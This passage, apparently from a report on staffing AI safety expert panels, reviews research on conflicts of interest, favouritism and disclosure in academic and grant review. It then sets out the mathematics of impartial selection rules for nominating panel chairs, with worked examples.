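Having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped a candidate as much as being one standard deviation above the other candidates on publications, citations, students supervised and thesis committees, all at once. Candidates who passed with this help had weaker research records both before the exam and in the five years after it. They may have had other virtues that only a close colleague could see, such as a willingness to help others. Zinovyeva and Bagues doubt that this could explain so large an advantage, and they conclude in the published version of the study (2015) that when advisers, colleagues and co-authors judge a candidate, their bias outweighs their better information.

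Under Spanish law, evaluators were supposed to step aside if they had a close personal connection with a candidate. The lottery assigned 832 professors to judge their own former PhD students, and 22 of them (2.6%) resigned from the committee, hardly more than the 2% of evaluators who were replaced for any reason. A recusal rule that relies on members to report their own conflicts may therefore achieve very little, at least where nobody else expects them to step aside.

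Close ties were also more common in small disciplines and helped candidates more there. This is discouraging for AI safety, a small field in which many of the leading people have worked or published together.

Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, reanalysed the Spanish data with a method that separates favours from information without waiting to see who turns out well. In simplified form, their model is

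chance of promotion = Φ((*x* + *B* − *a*) / *s*).

Here *x* is the merit visible on the candidate's CV, *a* is the standard for promotion, *B* is the favour shown to connected candidates, and Φ is the function that turns a score into a probability under a normal distribution. The spread *s* reflects what the committee knows about the candidate beyond the CV. For unconnected candidates, *B* is zero and *s* can be set to 1.

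A favour works like a lower standard, so it helps every connected candidate. Private information helps some and hurts others, because an adviser may know that a candidate with a thin CV is brilliant, or that one with a long CV leaves the work to co-authors. It also makes the CV a poorer guide to who gets promoted, which in the model means a larger *s*. One can estimate both effects by comparing how well CVs predict the results of connected and unconnected candidates. The method needs some restriction on how favours vary between candidates, since an arbitrary pattern of favours could look just like private information.

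For associate professorships, Bramoullé and Huremović find that weak ties brought information but no detectable favours, while strong ties brought both, and favours had the larger effect. For full professorships, they find favours from both weak and strong ties but no information effect, presumably because everyone in a discipline already knows what its senior people have done. Candidates for AI safety panels also tend to be senior. If they resemble the Spanish professors, a nominator who knows them personally may add little useful knowledge and still favour them.

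### Judging one's rivals

Connections can also work against a candidate if the judge wants the same prize. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) tested this in a laboratory in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*. Participants made pictures, submitted them to exhibitions and reviewed one another's submissions, some under more competitive conditions than others. Balietti's article in The Conversation, *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, gives the number of participants as 144.

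Competition made the pictures more varied, but it also led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. Times Higher Education reported that participants marked down their rivals to improve their own chances. Reviewers rejected more pictures as a result, including good ones, but the pictures they accepted were no better. A used the same tactic of marking down rivals in the chair election.

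The participants played a game with people they did not have to work with afterwards, whereas panel members have reputations to protect, which should restrain them. But nobody can identify a strategic vote in a secret ballot, and chairing a panel matters more than a place in an imaginary exhibition. The experiment makes it hard to assume that people will judge their rivals fairly just because the organisers ask them to, though it is weak evidence of how often real experts judge rivals unfairly.

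### The cost of excluding insiders

Excluding judges who have a stake in the outcome could reduce bias, but it could also lose expertise. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) estimates the effect of this trade-off at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of active scientists score its grant applications. A scientist may well favour work that resembles their own, but they are also the person most likely to know whether that work is any good.

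Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Simply comparing applicants who had many such reviewers with applicants who had few would not separate the effect of closeness from that of quality, since good scientists get more citations. But NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. These applicants should be equally good on average and differ only in how influential the reviewers who had cited them were. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* supports this assumption, reporting that applicants cited by permanent reviewers and those cited by temporary reviewers were of similar quality.

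To separate bias from expertise, Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists often apply with research that is nearly finished and publish it whether or not they get the grant. She matched the titles of successful and unsuccessful applications to papers the applicants published soon afterwards, and used those papers' citations to measure quality.

A reviewer who is biased toward their own speciality but no better informed about it will help both strong and weak proposals from it. One who is better informed but unbiased will help the strong proposals and harm the weak ones. Bias therefore shows up as an average advantage for applicants from the reviewer's speciality, and expertise as an extra gap between the strong and weak ones.

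In almost 100,000 NIH applications, Li found that reviewers who were close to an applicant were biased in the applicant's favor but also better at judging the quality of the work. Each additional permanent committee member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. But the link between quality and funding was also more than 50% stronger for applicants who had such a member on the committee. If committees had treated these applicants as if they had no connection to the influential members, they would have lost both the bias and the expertise, and the quality of NIH-funded research would have fallen by 2% to 3%, measured by later citations and publications.

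The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), makes the slightly more cautious claim that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, meaning they are at least as large. Even this claim counts against seeking only impartial reviewers, because that policy would take effort to enforce and might make decisions slightly worse.

This result calls for some caution because citations come largely from people in the same speciality, who may share the reviewers' tastes. Comparing existing applications can also miss damage done by bias. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that scientists who expect unfair treatment may put less work into their research in the first place.

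Closeness does not always lead to favouritism either. In a blinded experiment by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, cited in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), reviewers closer to a proposal's subject judged it more harshly. Reviewers who know a subject well may notice more faults. At the NIH, by contrast, the reviewers knew who the applicants were, so some of the favour that Li measured may have gone to people rather than to topics.

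The NIH reviewers' interest was mainly intellectual. They liked their own field but did not earn more when a related grant was funded. The study is a good argument for keeping experts with opinions and research agendas on review panels, but it does not show what happens when those experts also own shares in the applicant.

### Does disclosure help?

Disclosure is meant to let panels keep experts who have a stake in the outcome, because colleagues and readers can then discount what those experts say to allow for bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) suggests that disclosure can backfire. In its experiment, volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, others if it was high.

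Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20. When the second group had to disclose how they were paid, their suggestions rose to about $24. The volunteers discounted this advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they did worse than without disclosure. The researchers think advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and also exaggerated to counter the discount they expected.

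Later experiments have had mixed results. In 2013 Ismayilov and Potters published an experiment titled *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In 2014 Sah and Loewenstein reported that advisers who can choose whether to have a conflict of interest tend to avoid it if they will have to disclose it. This effect may be the most useful for panels, because a candidate can sell shares or end a consultancy before applying. The coin experiment is also a poor model of a panel in some respects, because its advisers were strangers with no reputation at stake and no fellow expert had looked into the same jar.

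Some institutions disclose authors' conflicts of interest to make reviewers more careful. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda whose authors had financial or institutional interests in the subject. The research institute RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure statement, reasoning that knowing about authors' conflicts sharpens reviewers' scrutiny. But in a randomised trial at a medical journal, reported in 2019 by John, Loewenstein and colleagues, reviewers who saw the authors' declarations rated papers about the same as reviewers who did not. RAND also asked its reviewers whether features of the method could favour the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Specific questions like these may work better than a declaration alone.

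Disclosure can only help if researchers disclose their ties. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals against public records of funding, employment and joint work. About half had recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that the journals' rules cover, and most of those articles did not mention them. Among 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

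About a third of the journals' academic editors also had ties to these companies. Editors are supposed to recuse themselves from papers by their current or recent co-authors, but such papers made up 11% of those that editors with recent ties handled. The team found no editor without ties who had handled such a paper. Public records showed only 14% of the company funding listed on editors' CVs, so the true figures are probably higher. An appointing authority would do well to look up its candidates' ties.

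### Industry money in AI research

The companies in that study are also major AI developers, and AI research has close links with industry. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, labelled author affiliations on 58,687 papers about language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Across the whole period, 28% had an author from a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. Papers funded by large technology companies also tend to be more influential. According to Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cite one another.

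These studies count ties and citations. They do not test whether a company's money changes what researchers conclude about its models, and a company paper may attract citations simply because the company has more computing power. Health researchers have tested whether sponsorship is linked to conclusions. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the researcher Lisa Bero described a comparison of review articles on secondhand smoke. Reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry were almost 90 times more likely to conclude that the smoke was not harmful, and sponsorship was the only factor associated with the conclusion. Tobacco is an extreme case, and it would be unfair to assume that AI is like it, but the comparison shows that reviewers of the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions.

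The closest such test for technology companies looks at which topics researchers study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted their 295 articles into five groups by topic. Articles with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. Companies may prefer to discuss their users' mistakes, they may fund the topics on which they want help, or researchers who criticise platforms may avoid their money. In any of these cases, a panel recruited from the best-known researchers would know more about why people share misinformation than about how platforms behave.

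### What carries over to AI safety panels

Many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers. Others have worked for developers, taken grants from them or tested their models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that excluding everyone with a past connection would probably be impractical and undesirable. Social media research illustrates the difficulty, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that nearly all authors with six or more articles in the journals they studied had a tie to industry.

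Li's results support this view about knowledge. Someone who has trained or tested an advanced model knows things that an outsider would struggle to learn, perhaps more so than in biomedicine, because developers keep much of their work secret. But a former employee who sells their shares still knows how the company tests its models, so the case for keeping insiders on a panel is much stronger than the case for letting them keep their stakes. Selling shares will not remove loyalty to old colleagues, and if experts with ties to a company were partly sympathetic to it already, as the drug votes hint, some of that bias will also remain.

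Working for several companies may do less to keep a panelist impartial in AI than in medicine. When the FDA considers one company's drug, the sponsor and its competitors often want opposite results, so a consultant to all of them has mixed incentives. An AI panel may be asked whether a whole class of models is dangerous. Every developer might want the answer to be no, and then an evaluator who works for five of them has the same incentive as one who works for one.

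How much a bias matters depends on the voting rule. Suppose a panel of 60 needs 31 votes to issue an alert, as in the EU, and each member independently has an even chance of supporting it. The alert then passes about 45% of the time. If 12 members have an exclusive tie to the developer, and it shifts their odds as much as Pham-Kanter's estimate for drug votes, the alert loses little more than one vote on average, but its chance of passing falls to about a third. This is close to the worst case, since the same 12 members would change almost nothing on a lopsided question. The estimate from drug votes may also be wrong for AI. FDA committees judge clinical trials against a settled legal standard, while experts on AI risk disagree about what the evidence is, which leaves more room for interests to influence their answers.

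The Spanish evidence applies more directly because it concerns choosing people. It suggests consulting a candidate's distant acquaintances before their co-authors, and having someone other than the nominator check how close the nominator and candidate are. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and calls for research on when they sway people who evaluate AI. An expert who has argued for years that AI will be catastrophic, or that such fears are absurd, may find it very hard to vote the other way even with no money at stake.

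## Can a voting rule stop nominators from helping themselves?

An appointing authority can look up an expert's financial ties, but it cannot see why the expert left a rival off a ballot. It can, however, count the ballots with an impartial rule, which removes the selfish reason to withhold a vote. Such rules sometimes choose people with few nominations, and much of the theory is about how much of this problem is unavoidable.

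Theorists draw the *n* people as dots and each nomination as an arrow from the nominator to the nominee. Nobody may name themselves. A selection rule turns the arrows into a chance of winning for each person. Write xᵢ for person i's own ballot, x₋ᵢ for everybody else's ballots and fᵢ for i's chance of winning. The rule is impartial if

fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = fᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ)

for every person i, any two ballots xᵢ and xᵢ′ that i might cast, and any ballots of the others. A deterministic rule does not use chance, so every fᵢ is either 0 or 1. Some results assume single nominations, where everyone names exactly one person, as in the chair election. Others assume approval ballots, where people may name as many others as they like, or nobody.

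### Why rules without chance fall short

Suppose A and B name each other and one of them has to win, say A. If B stops naming A, impartiality means B still loses. So A still wins, now with no nominations, while B has one. This rule's guaranteed share α is therefore zero.

Alon and colleagues proved that with approval ballots, no deterministic impartial rule that always selects *k* of *n* people can guarantee any fixed share above zero of the nominations received by the *k* most-nominated people. This holds for every *k* from 1 to *n* − 1, so adding seats does not help. Even a rule that leaves out just one person must sometimes leave out the only person nominated.

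The proof counts seats and checks whether the total is odd or even. When everybody abstains, at least one person misses out. Call one such person P, and suppose each of the others either names P or abstains, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases. If anyone names P, then P is the only person with a nomination, so a rule with α above zero must choose P, leaving *k* − 1 seats for the others. If nobody names P, the others fill all *k* seats. Over all the cases, the others fill (*k* − 1) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 seats, which is odd. But under an impartial rule, a person's choice between naming P and abstaining can't affect whether that person wins a seat. Each of the others therefore wins in an even number of cases, so the total must also be even, which is a contradiction.

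This proof relies on abstentions, so it does not cover the chair election. Holzman and Moulin proved the harder result for single nominations. They showed that no deterministic impartial rule can both

- never choose a person whom nobody named, and
- always choose a person whom everybody else named.

Suppose there were such a rule for four people, W, X, Y and Z. We can shuffle their names at random before applying it and restore them afterwards. The shuffled rule treats everyone alike, and it is still impartial and has both properties. The table shows one set of ballots and three ways a single person could change it.

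| Ballots | W names | X names | Y names | Z names | Chances of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Y | W | X | W | W 1/2, X 1/4, Y 1/4, Z 0 |
| X switches to Z | Y | **Z** | X | W | 1/4 each |
| W switches to X | **X** | W | X | W | W 1/2, X 1/2 |
| Y switches to W | Y | W | **W** | W | Y 1/4, W 3/4 |

In the second row the nominations form a ring, so all four people have the same chance. Only X's ballot differs between the first two rows, so X must also have a chance of 1/4 in the first row. In the third row, W and X are in identical positions and nobody names Y or Z, so W and X have 1/2 each. W's chance in the first row is therefore 1/2 too, and Y gets the remaining 1/4. Y keeps that 1/4 in the last row, which leaves W with 3/4. But the other three all name W in that row, so the rule was supposed to choose W for certain. For larger groups, Holzman and Moulin show with a longer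 counting argument that the chance would have to be (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is also less than 1.

When each of *n* panel members nominates one person, a deterministic rule that always fills the seat cannot guarantee a winner with more than 1/(*n* − 1) of the highest nomination total, or 1/59 on a panel of 60. Letting one fixed member choose the winner achieves this guarantee, because the winner then has at least one nomination.

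### Deterministic rules that a panel could use

Each workable deterministic rule has a drawback. Majority with default, described earlier, can choose a default chair whom nobody nominated. Holzman and Moulin also describe a variant in which one member's ballot names the default. If C has this role in the chair election, B becomes the default and wins because nobody else reaches three nominations. This variant never chooses a person without nominations, but C can never become chair, even if everyone wants C.

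For groups of seven or more, Holzman and Moulin suggest dividing people into districts, such as the machine learning researchers, the lawyers and the security experts on a panel. Anyone nominated by a majority of their own district is a local winner. The local winner with the most nominations from everyone else then wins overall. If no district has a local winner, a default member wins. That member's ballot does not count when the districts pick their local winners, which keeps the rule impartial. Specialists often know their own field's candidates best, so the default may rarely be needed if there are many districts.

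These rules work only if each ballot can be matched to the person who cast it. Holzman and Moulin proved that a deterministic impartial rule that always fills the seat and uses only the nomination totals must choose the same person however people vote. If a rule treats all unsigned ballots alike, and no one's ballot can affect their own chances, then no ballot can affect anyone's chances. To use these rules, a committee that votes by secret ballot would therefore have to let a secretary or a computer match ballots to names.

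Another option is to leave the seat empty unless someone has more than half the nominations. This works with secret ballots, since nobody can add to their own total and two people cannot both have a majority. The EU panel's requirement of 31 votes is a rule of this kind if there is one round and members cannot vote for themselves. According to Olckers and Walsh, Mackenzie showed in 2020 that this majority rule is the only deterministic impartial rule that works with secret ballots, treats all candidates alike, always chooses a unanimous favourite and never penalises anyone for an extra nomination.

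### Splitting the group at random

Rules that use chance can guarantee much more. The random partition rule of Alon and colleagues assigns each person by coin toss to be a voter or a candidate. The candidate with the most nominations from the voters wins. The rule is impartial because voters cannot win and candidates' ballots do not count.

For one seat, the rule guarantees that the winner has, on average, at least a quarter of the highest nomination total, Δ. The person with Δ nominations is a candidate half the time. When they are, on average half of their nominators are voters, so they have Δ/2 countable nominations on average, and the winner has at least as many. Over all coin flips, the winner therefore averages at least Δ/4. The average can be this low when the whole group makes only one nomination, because it counts only if the coins make the nominator a voter and the nominee a candidate,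 which happens a quarter of the time.

In the chair election, if the coins make C, D and E the voters, B beats A by two to one. If they make A, B and C the voters, D or E becomes chair with no nominations.

The rule does better when the favourite has more support. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, calculated that its guaranteed share rises to 3/8 when the top total is two, to about 0.44 when it is ten, and towards 1/2 as the total grows. They also extended the rule to *m* groups, considered one after another so that more ballots count. This guarantees a share of (*m* − 1)/(2*m*), which is 1/4 for two groups and 9/20 for ten.

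When people may abstain, no impartial rule for filling one seat can guarantee that the winner's nominations will average more than half the highest total. Suppose that A and B nominate each other and everyone else abstains. Their chances of winning add up to at most 1, so one of them, say A, has a chance of at most 1/2. If A withdraws the nomination of B, A's chance stays the same because the rule is impartial, but A is now the only person with a nomination. The winner therefore has at most half a nomination on average, while the highest total is one.

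### The permutation rule

Fischer and Klimm reached this limit with the permutation rule, which in effect puts each person in a group of their own. It lines everyone up in random order and makes the first person the leader. Each person after that is a newcomer who challenges the leader as follows:

1. Count the newcomer's nominations from people earlier in the line, ignoring the leader's ballot.
2. If this number at least equals the leader's recorded total, the newcomer becomes the leader. Otherwise the leader stays.
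3. Record a new leader's total as all their nominations from people earlier in the line, now including the old leader's ballot.

Whoever leads at the end wins. The rule is impartial because it uses a person's ballot only after that person can no longer win.

In the chair election, suppose the random order is C, D, A, E, B and everyone votes honestly.

| Newcomer | Newcomer's count | Leader's total | Result |
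|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | C has 0 | D leads with 0 |
| A | 0 | D has 0 | A leads with 1, from D |
| E | 0 | A has 1 | A stays |
| B | 2, from C and E | A has 1 | B leads and wins |

If A dishonestly names C instead of B, the table stays the same and B still wins, because the rule ignores A's ballot while A is leading.

A different order can give a worse result. Suppose the order is B, C, D, A, E. B leads first, but C takes the lead because C's count of zero ties B's. D then replaces C in the same way. A has nominations from B and D, so A replaces D. E has no nominations, so A wins with two even though B has three. B loses because B went first, before any nominations from B's supporters could count.

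With honest ballots, B wins in 74 of the 120 possible orders and A wins in the other 46, so the winner has about 2.6 nominations on average, or 87% of B's three. If A lies and names C instead, A still wins in exactly 46 orders, so the lie cannot help A, but it reduces B's wins to 50 and gives C the other 24.

To see why the permutation rule guarantees 1/2, imagine that each person arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, and that the rule lines people up in that order. Let *a* be the most nominations that anyone except the favourite receives from people who arrived before them, not counting the favourite's ballot. Two facts follow from the steps above.

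- The winner has at least *a* nominations, because no one can end up with more nominations from earlier arrivals than the final leader has.
- The favourite wins if more than *a* of their nominators arrive before them. Ignoring the leader's ballot costs the favourite at most one nomination, and a tie is enough to take the lead. Nobody who arrives later can match the favourite's total.

Assume *a* is less than Δ, since otherwise the winner has at least Δ nominations anyway. Write sₐ₊₁ for the arrival time of the favourite's nominator number *a* + 1, in order of arrival. The favourite arrives after that nominator with probability 1 − sₐ₊₁. So the winner's average number of nominations is at least

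*a* + (1 − sₐ₊₁)(Δ − *a*) = Δ − (Δ − *a*)sₐ₊₁.

There are Δ − *a* nominators from that one onward, and they all arrive at sₐ₊₁ or later, so their arrival times add up to at least (Δ − *a*)sₐ₊₁. The winner therefore has on average at least Δ minus the sum of all the nominators' arrival times. The Δ nominators arrive at time 1/2 on average, so the winner has on average at least Δ − Δ/2 = Δ/2 nominations.

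Fischer and Klimm point out that the permutation rule cannot keep ballots anonymous because it handles them one by one, while the version with a few large groups offers partial anonymity. The permutation rule also does not stop people from colluding. Alon and colleagues proved that if a rule never lets two people both gain by coordinating their ballots, its guaranteed share is at most *k*/(*n* − 1). Drawing names at random, without using the ballots, guarantees almost as much, *k*/*n*.

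### Better guarantees for single nominations

The limit of 1/2 depends on abstentions, so rules can do better when everyone has to name exactly one person. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection*, proved that the permutation rule then guarantees exactly 2/3. More precisely, for an even top total Δ, it guarantees

(3Δ + 2)/(4Δ + 4).

The guaranteed share is 2/3 when the top total is two or three, about 0.73 when it is ten, and close to 3/4 when it is very large. An odd top total above one has the same guaranteed share as the even number just below it. If the top total is one, everybody has exactly one nomination, so any choice is optimal.

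They then found a slightly better rule. For groups of six or more, it uses the permutation rule about 79% of the time. The rest of the time, it uses a modified version of an older rule that gives a runner-up some chance of winning. This mixture guarantees 2105/3147 of the top total, or about 0.669. Cembrano and colleagues still listed it as the best known result in October 2025.

In large groups with single nominations, no impartial rule can guarantee that the winner has, on average, more than 3/4 as many nominations as the most-nominated person. For any such rule, there are ballots on which one person has two nominations, everyone else has at most one, and impartiality limits the favourite's chance of winning to about 1/2. The winner then has at most about 1.5 nominations on average. The 3/4 limit is slightly lower for smaller groups, and a rule that has to work for groups of every size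 cannot guarantee more than 76/105, or about 0.724. The 2023 paper left open whether any rule comes close to 3/4 in large groups.

A very small group can put all the ballots in a box, draw one, and appoint the person it names. Each person's chance of winning is their number of nominations divided by *n*, which their own ballot cannot affect. With single nominations, this guarantees a share of 1/2 + 1/*n*, or 0.7 for five people, which is more than the permutation rule's 2/3. In the chair election, B becomes chair with probability 3/5 and A with probability 2/5. According to Olckers and Walsh, Mackenzie proved in 2015 that this is the only impartial rule for single nominations that works with secret ballots and never chooses someone without nominations. In large groups, the guarantee falls towards 1/2, and many panels might find it hard to accept a chair picked by one random member.

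### Measuring the gap instead of the share

The share can make a small loss look severe. If a rule passes over someone with one nomination for someone with none, it scores zero, the same as if it had passed over someone with 59. *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2019) proposes measuring the difference between the two totals instead. Robert Lewandowski won FIFA's award for the best men's footballer of 2021 with 48 votes to Lionel Messi's 44. Lewandowski had voted for Messi, who had not voted for him. A rule that chose Messi would have fallen short by four votes.

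Caragiannis and colleagues designed a rule for single nominations that starts by drawing a random sample of members. If a sampled member nominated someone outside the sample, that person becomes a candidate. The rule then counts the original ballots of everyone who is not a candidate, and the candidate with the most nominations wins. If the sampled members nominated only one another, nobody wins. The rule is impartial because people cannot make themselves candidates, and candidates' ballots do not count in the final vote.

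A favourite with many supporters will probably have one of them in the sample. Once the favourite is a candidate, the rule ignores few of their nominations, since a sample of *r* people can name at most *r* candidates. The proof gives an average gap of at most

2(*r* − 1) + (*n* + 1)/(*r* + 1).

With *n* = 60 and *r* = 5, this comes to about 18 nominations. The best sample size and the gap both grow like √*n*, so the gap is small relative to a large electorate but not relative to a typical panel.

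A rule that doesn't use chance can do almost as well if it may leave the seat empty. *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* (Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) describes one. The rule deletes the ballot of the person with the most nominations, updates the totals, and continues down the list until it has deleted the ballots of everyone at or above a threshold. The person with the most remaining nominations wins if their total reaches a second, higher threshold. With suitable thresholds, the rule is impartial and the gap is never more than √(8*n*), or about 22 on a panel of 60. Under majority with default, the gap can be about 30. The guarantee is worthless for five people, because √(8*n*) is more than six and nobody can have more than four nominations.

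Approval ballots make this much harder. The same paper shows that no deterministic impartial rule can guarantee a gap below *n* − 1, even if the rule may leave the seat empty. For any such rule, there is a set of ballots where everybody else nominates the same person, but the rule chooses nobody or someone with no nominations. Caragiannis and colleagues give a randomised rule for approval ballots whose gap grows roughly like *n*^(2/3).

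If the gap grows more slowly than *n*, the winner's share approaches 1 when the favourite's total is large enough. Olckers and Walsh describe a "slicing" rule by Bousquet and colleagues that also achieves nearly the full share when the favourite is very popular. The poor guarantees therefore mostly reflect small groups and weak support, but a chair election on a small panel with several candidates has both.

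### Nominations and merit

All of these guarantees are measured in nominations, but an appointing authority wants the best expert, not the most popular one. This is a serious objection to using α to compare rules, because a candidate with half as many nominations as another is not therefore half as good, and may well be better.

How much this matters depends on what a nomination means. Olckers and Walsh distinguish matters of opinion from questions with a true answer that someone could in principle check. If a society gives an award to its members' favourite colleague, the nominations themselves are the standard for who should win, and the objection has little force. Competence to judge AI systems is closer to the second kind, so nominations are evidence of merit, and losing some of them matters only if it leads to worse choices.

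Suppose, for example, that B is the best of the five experts and A the second best. C, D and E each have an independent 70% chance of recognising this and naming B, and otherwise name A. B names A, and A, if honest, names B. Plain counting then makes B chair 78% of the time, compared with 62% under the permutation rule. So impartiality has a real drawback even when the rules are judged by how often they choose the best expert.

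Plain counting does worse if A names C instead. B then wins 34% of the time if ties are broken alphabetically, which favors A, or 56% if they are broken by a coin toss. The permutation rule is better if the probability that A would lie is above about 36% with alphabetical tie-breaking, or about 73% with a coin toss. A panel whose members are mostly honest may therefore choose better chairs by counting votes and breaking ties fairly. One false ballot also changes the result less often in a larger group.

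There is evidence that people lie when they have something to gain. Olckers and Walsh cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which employees gave lower grades to coworkers who were eligible for the same promotion, but tended to inflate the grades of others. But in an experiment by Stelmakh and colleagues, many participants who were encouraged to manipulate their rankings of one another did it badly at first. Some reversed their honest ranking, which did not help them. Withholding a single nomination from an obvious rival is much easier, so panel members would probably do it correctly the first time.

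Impartial rules also don't correct mistakes that honest nominators share. If everyone overrates the same famous professor, that professor gets the most nominations, and a rule with a high α will probably choose them. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a paper on peer review, similarly argues that when applicants judge one another's work, impartiality does not settle whether the process favours safe work over controversial work. It cites Merrifield and Saari, who designed a system for astronomers to judge one another's requests for telescope time and worried most that it might drift towards "conservative mediocrity". A safety panel could have the same problem if its members honestly nominate only people whose views nobody minds.

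## What changes when a panel has many seats, quotas and few reviews per candidate?

Most of the rules above choose one person from a group whose members all know one another. But a panel may have 40 or 60 seats, a limit on members from any one country, and far more candidates than a nominator could assess. Extra seats make impartial selection easier, as long as the rule is allowed to leave some of them empty.

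### Why it helps to leave a seat empty

An exact rule always fills all *k* seats, while an inexact rule may leave some empty. The earlier proof that no deterministic impartial rule can guarantee any share of the nominations relies on counting filled seats, so it covers only exact rules. An inexact rule can avoid the proof's contradiction by filling fewer seats on some ballots.

Letting a rule choose nobody doesn't help when there is only one seat. Suppose A names B and B abstains. A rule with α above zero must choose B, the only person with a nomination. If B names A instead of abstaining, B still wins, because B's own ballot can't affect whether B is chosen. The same argument with the names swapped shows that A wins too. So both must win when they name each other, which is impossible with one seat.

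*Impartial Selection and the Power of Up to Two Choices* (Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm, 2017) describes a deterministic rule that chooses one or two people who together have at least half as many nominations as the top two combined. No deterministic impartial rule for two seats can guarantee more. The rule follows the same steps as the permutation rule, but in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, instead of a random one. It runs through the order once forwards and once backwards, and the leader at the end of each run gets a seat. If the same person wins both runs, the other seat stays empty.

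The rule is impartial because each run is impartial. It also guarantees that the winners have at least half as many nominations as any two people have between them. The person with the most nominations, the favourite, has Δ of them, each from someone earlier or later in the order. The forward winner has at least as many nominations from people earlier in the order as the favourite has, and the backward winner has at least as many from people later in the order. Together, the winners therefore have at least Δ nominations. No two people have more than 2Δ between them, so Δ is at least half of any pair's total.

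On the honest ballots from the chair election, B wins both the forward and backward runs through the alphabetical order. B has three nominations, whereas A and B together have five. If A names C instead, C wins the forward run and B wins the backward one, so A still doesn't get a seat.

The appointing authority could safely give an empty seat to somebody from outside the group of nominators. If the seat went to the runner-up instead, A's own ballot would again decide whether A won, because A would get the seat by naming B and lose it by naming C.

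Randomised rules also do better when they are allowed to leave a seat empty. For two seats, Bjelde and colleagues give one rule that guarantees 7/12 if it must fill both, and another that guarantees 2/3 if it need not.

### Recounting without a person's own ballot

Another approach recounts the votes once for each person, leaving out that person's ballot, and gives a seat to everyone who comes top of their own recount. The rule is impartial because nobody's ballot can affect whether they get a seat themselves. Tamura and Ohseto proposed a version for ballots with one name, which never chooses more than two people. *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) extends it to ballots with up to *d* names. The extended rule chooses at most *d* + 1 people, each with at most one nomination fewer than the leader.

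The limit is *d* + 1 because a winner who trails another candidate in the full count can overtake them in the recount only by having nominated them. The lowest-placed winner must therefore have nominated all the other winners, and could make only *d* nominations.

In the chair election, this rule chooses both A and B. Without A's ballot, A and B tie at two votes each, and A wins the alphabetical tie-break. Without B's ballot, B leads by three votes to one. If A names C instead, the winners don't change.

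This would suit a panel that wants two equal co-chairs. If the winner with more nominations became chair and the other became vice-chair, A would again gain by naming C, because that would reduce B to two nominations and let A win the tie-break. A panel that wants a chair and a vice-chair would have to assign the posts without using the ballots, perhaps by tossing a coin.

A rule that chooses only the most-nominated people cannot be impartial, even if it can choose any number of them. Suppose A names B, B names C and C names A. If A named C instead, C would have two nominations and be the only winner. A would then lose, so by impartiality A must also lose when naming B. The same reasoning rules out B and C, so the rule chooses nobody even though everyone has a nomination.

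When people can name as many others as they like, the recount may produce too many winners. Cembrano and colleagues showed how to choose at most *k* of *n* people while keeping every winner's total within

⌊(*n* − 2)/(*k* − 1)⌋ + 1

nominations of the top, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This covers ballots with any number of names, provided that all nominations count equally. For a group of 60, it gives:

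| Most people the rule may choose | Largest gap between a winner and the top |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 11 | 6 |
| 30 | 3 |
| 60 | 1 |

To choose at most five people, the rule ignores each person's nominations of the 14 people just ahead of them in the tie-breaking order. A candidate loses at most 14 nominations, and the recount can add one more to the gap. In return, winners with equal totals must be at least 15 places apart in the order, so there can be only a few of them.

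With two seats the guarantee rules nothing out, since nobody can have more than 59 nominations. The rule may also pass over someone with more nominations than one of the winners. That would be hard to explain to the loser, but no impartial rule with a useful limit on the gap can always avoid it if people may name *k* or more others. It is not known whether a better trade-off between the number of winners and the gap is possible.

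### Larger panels

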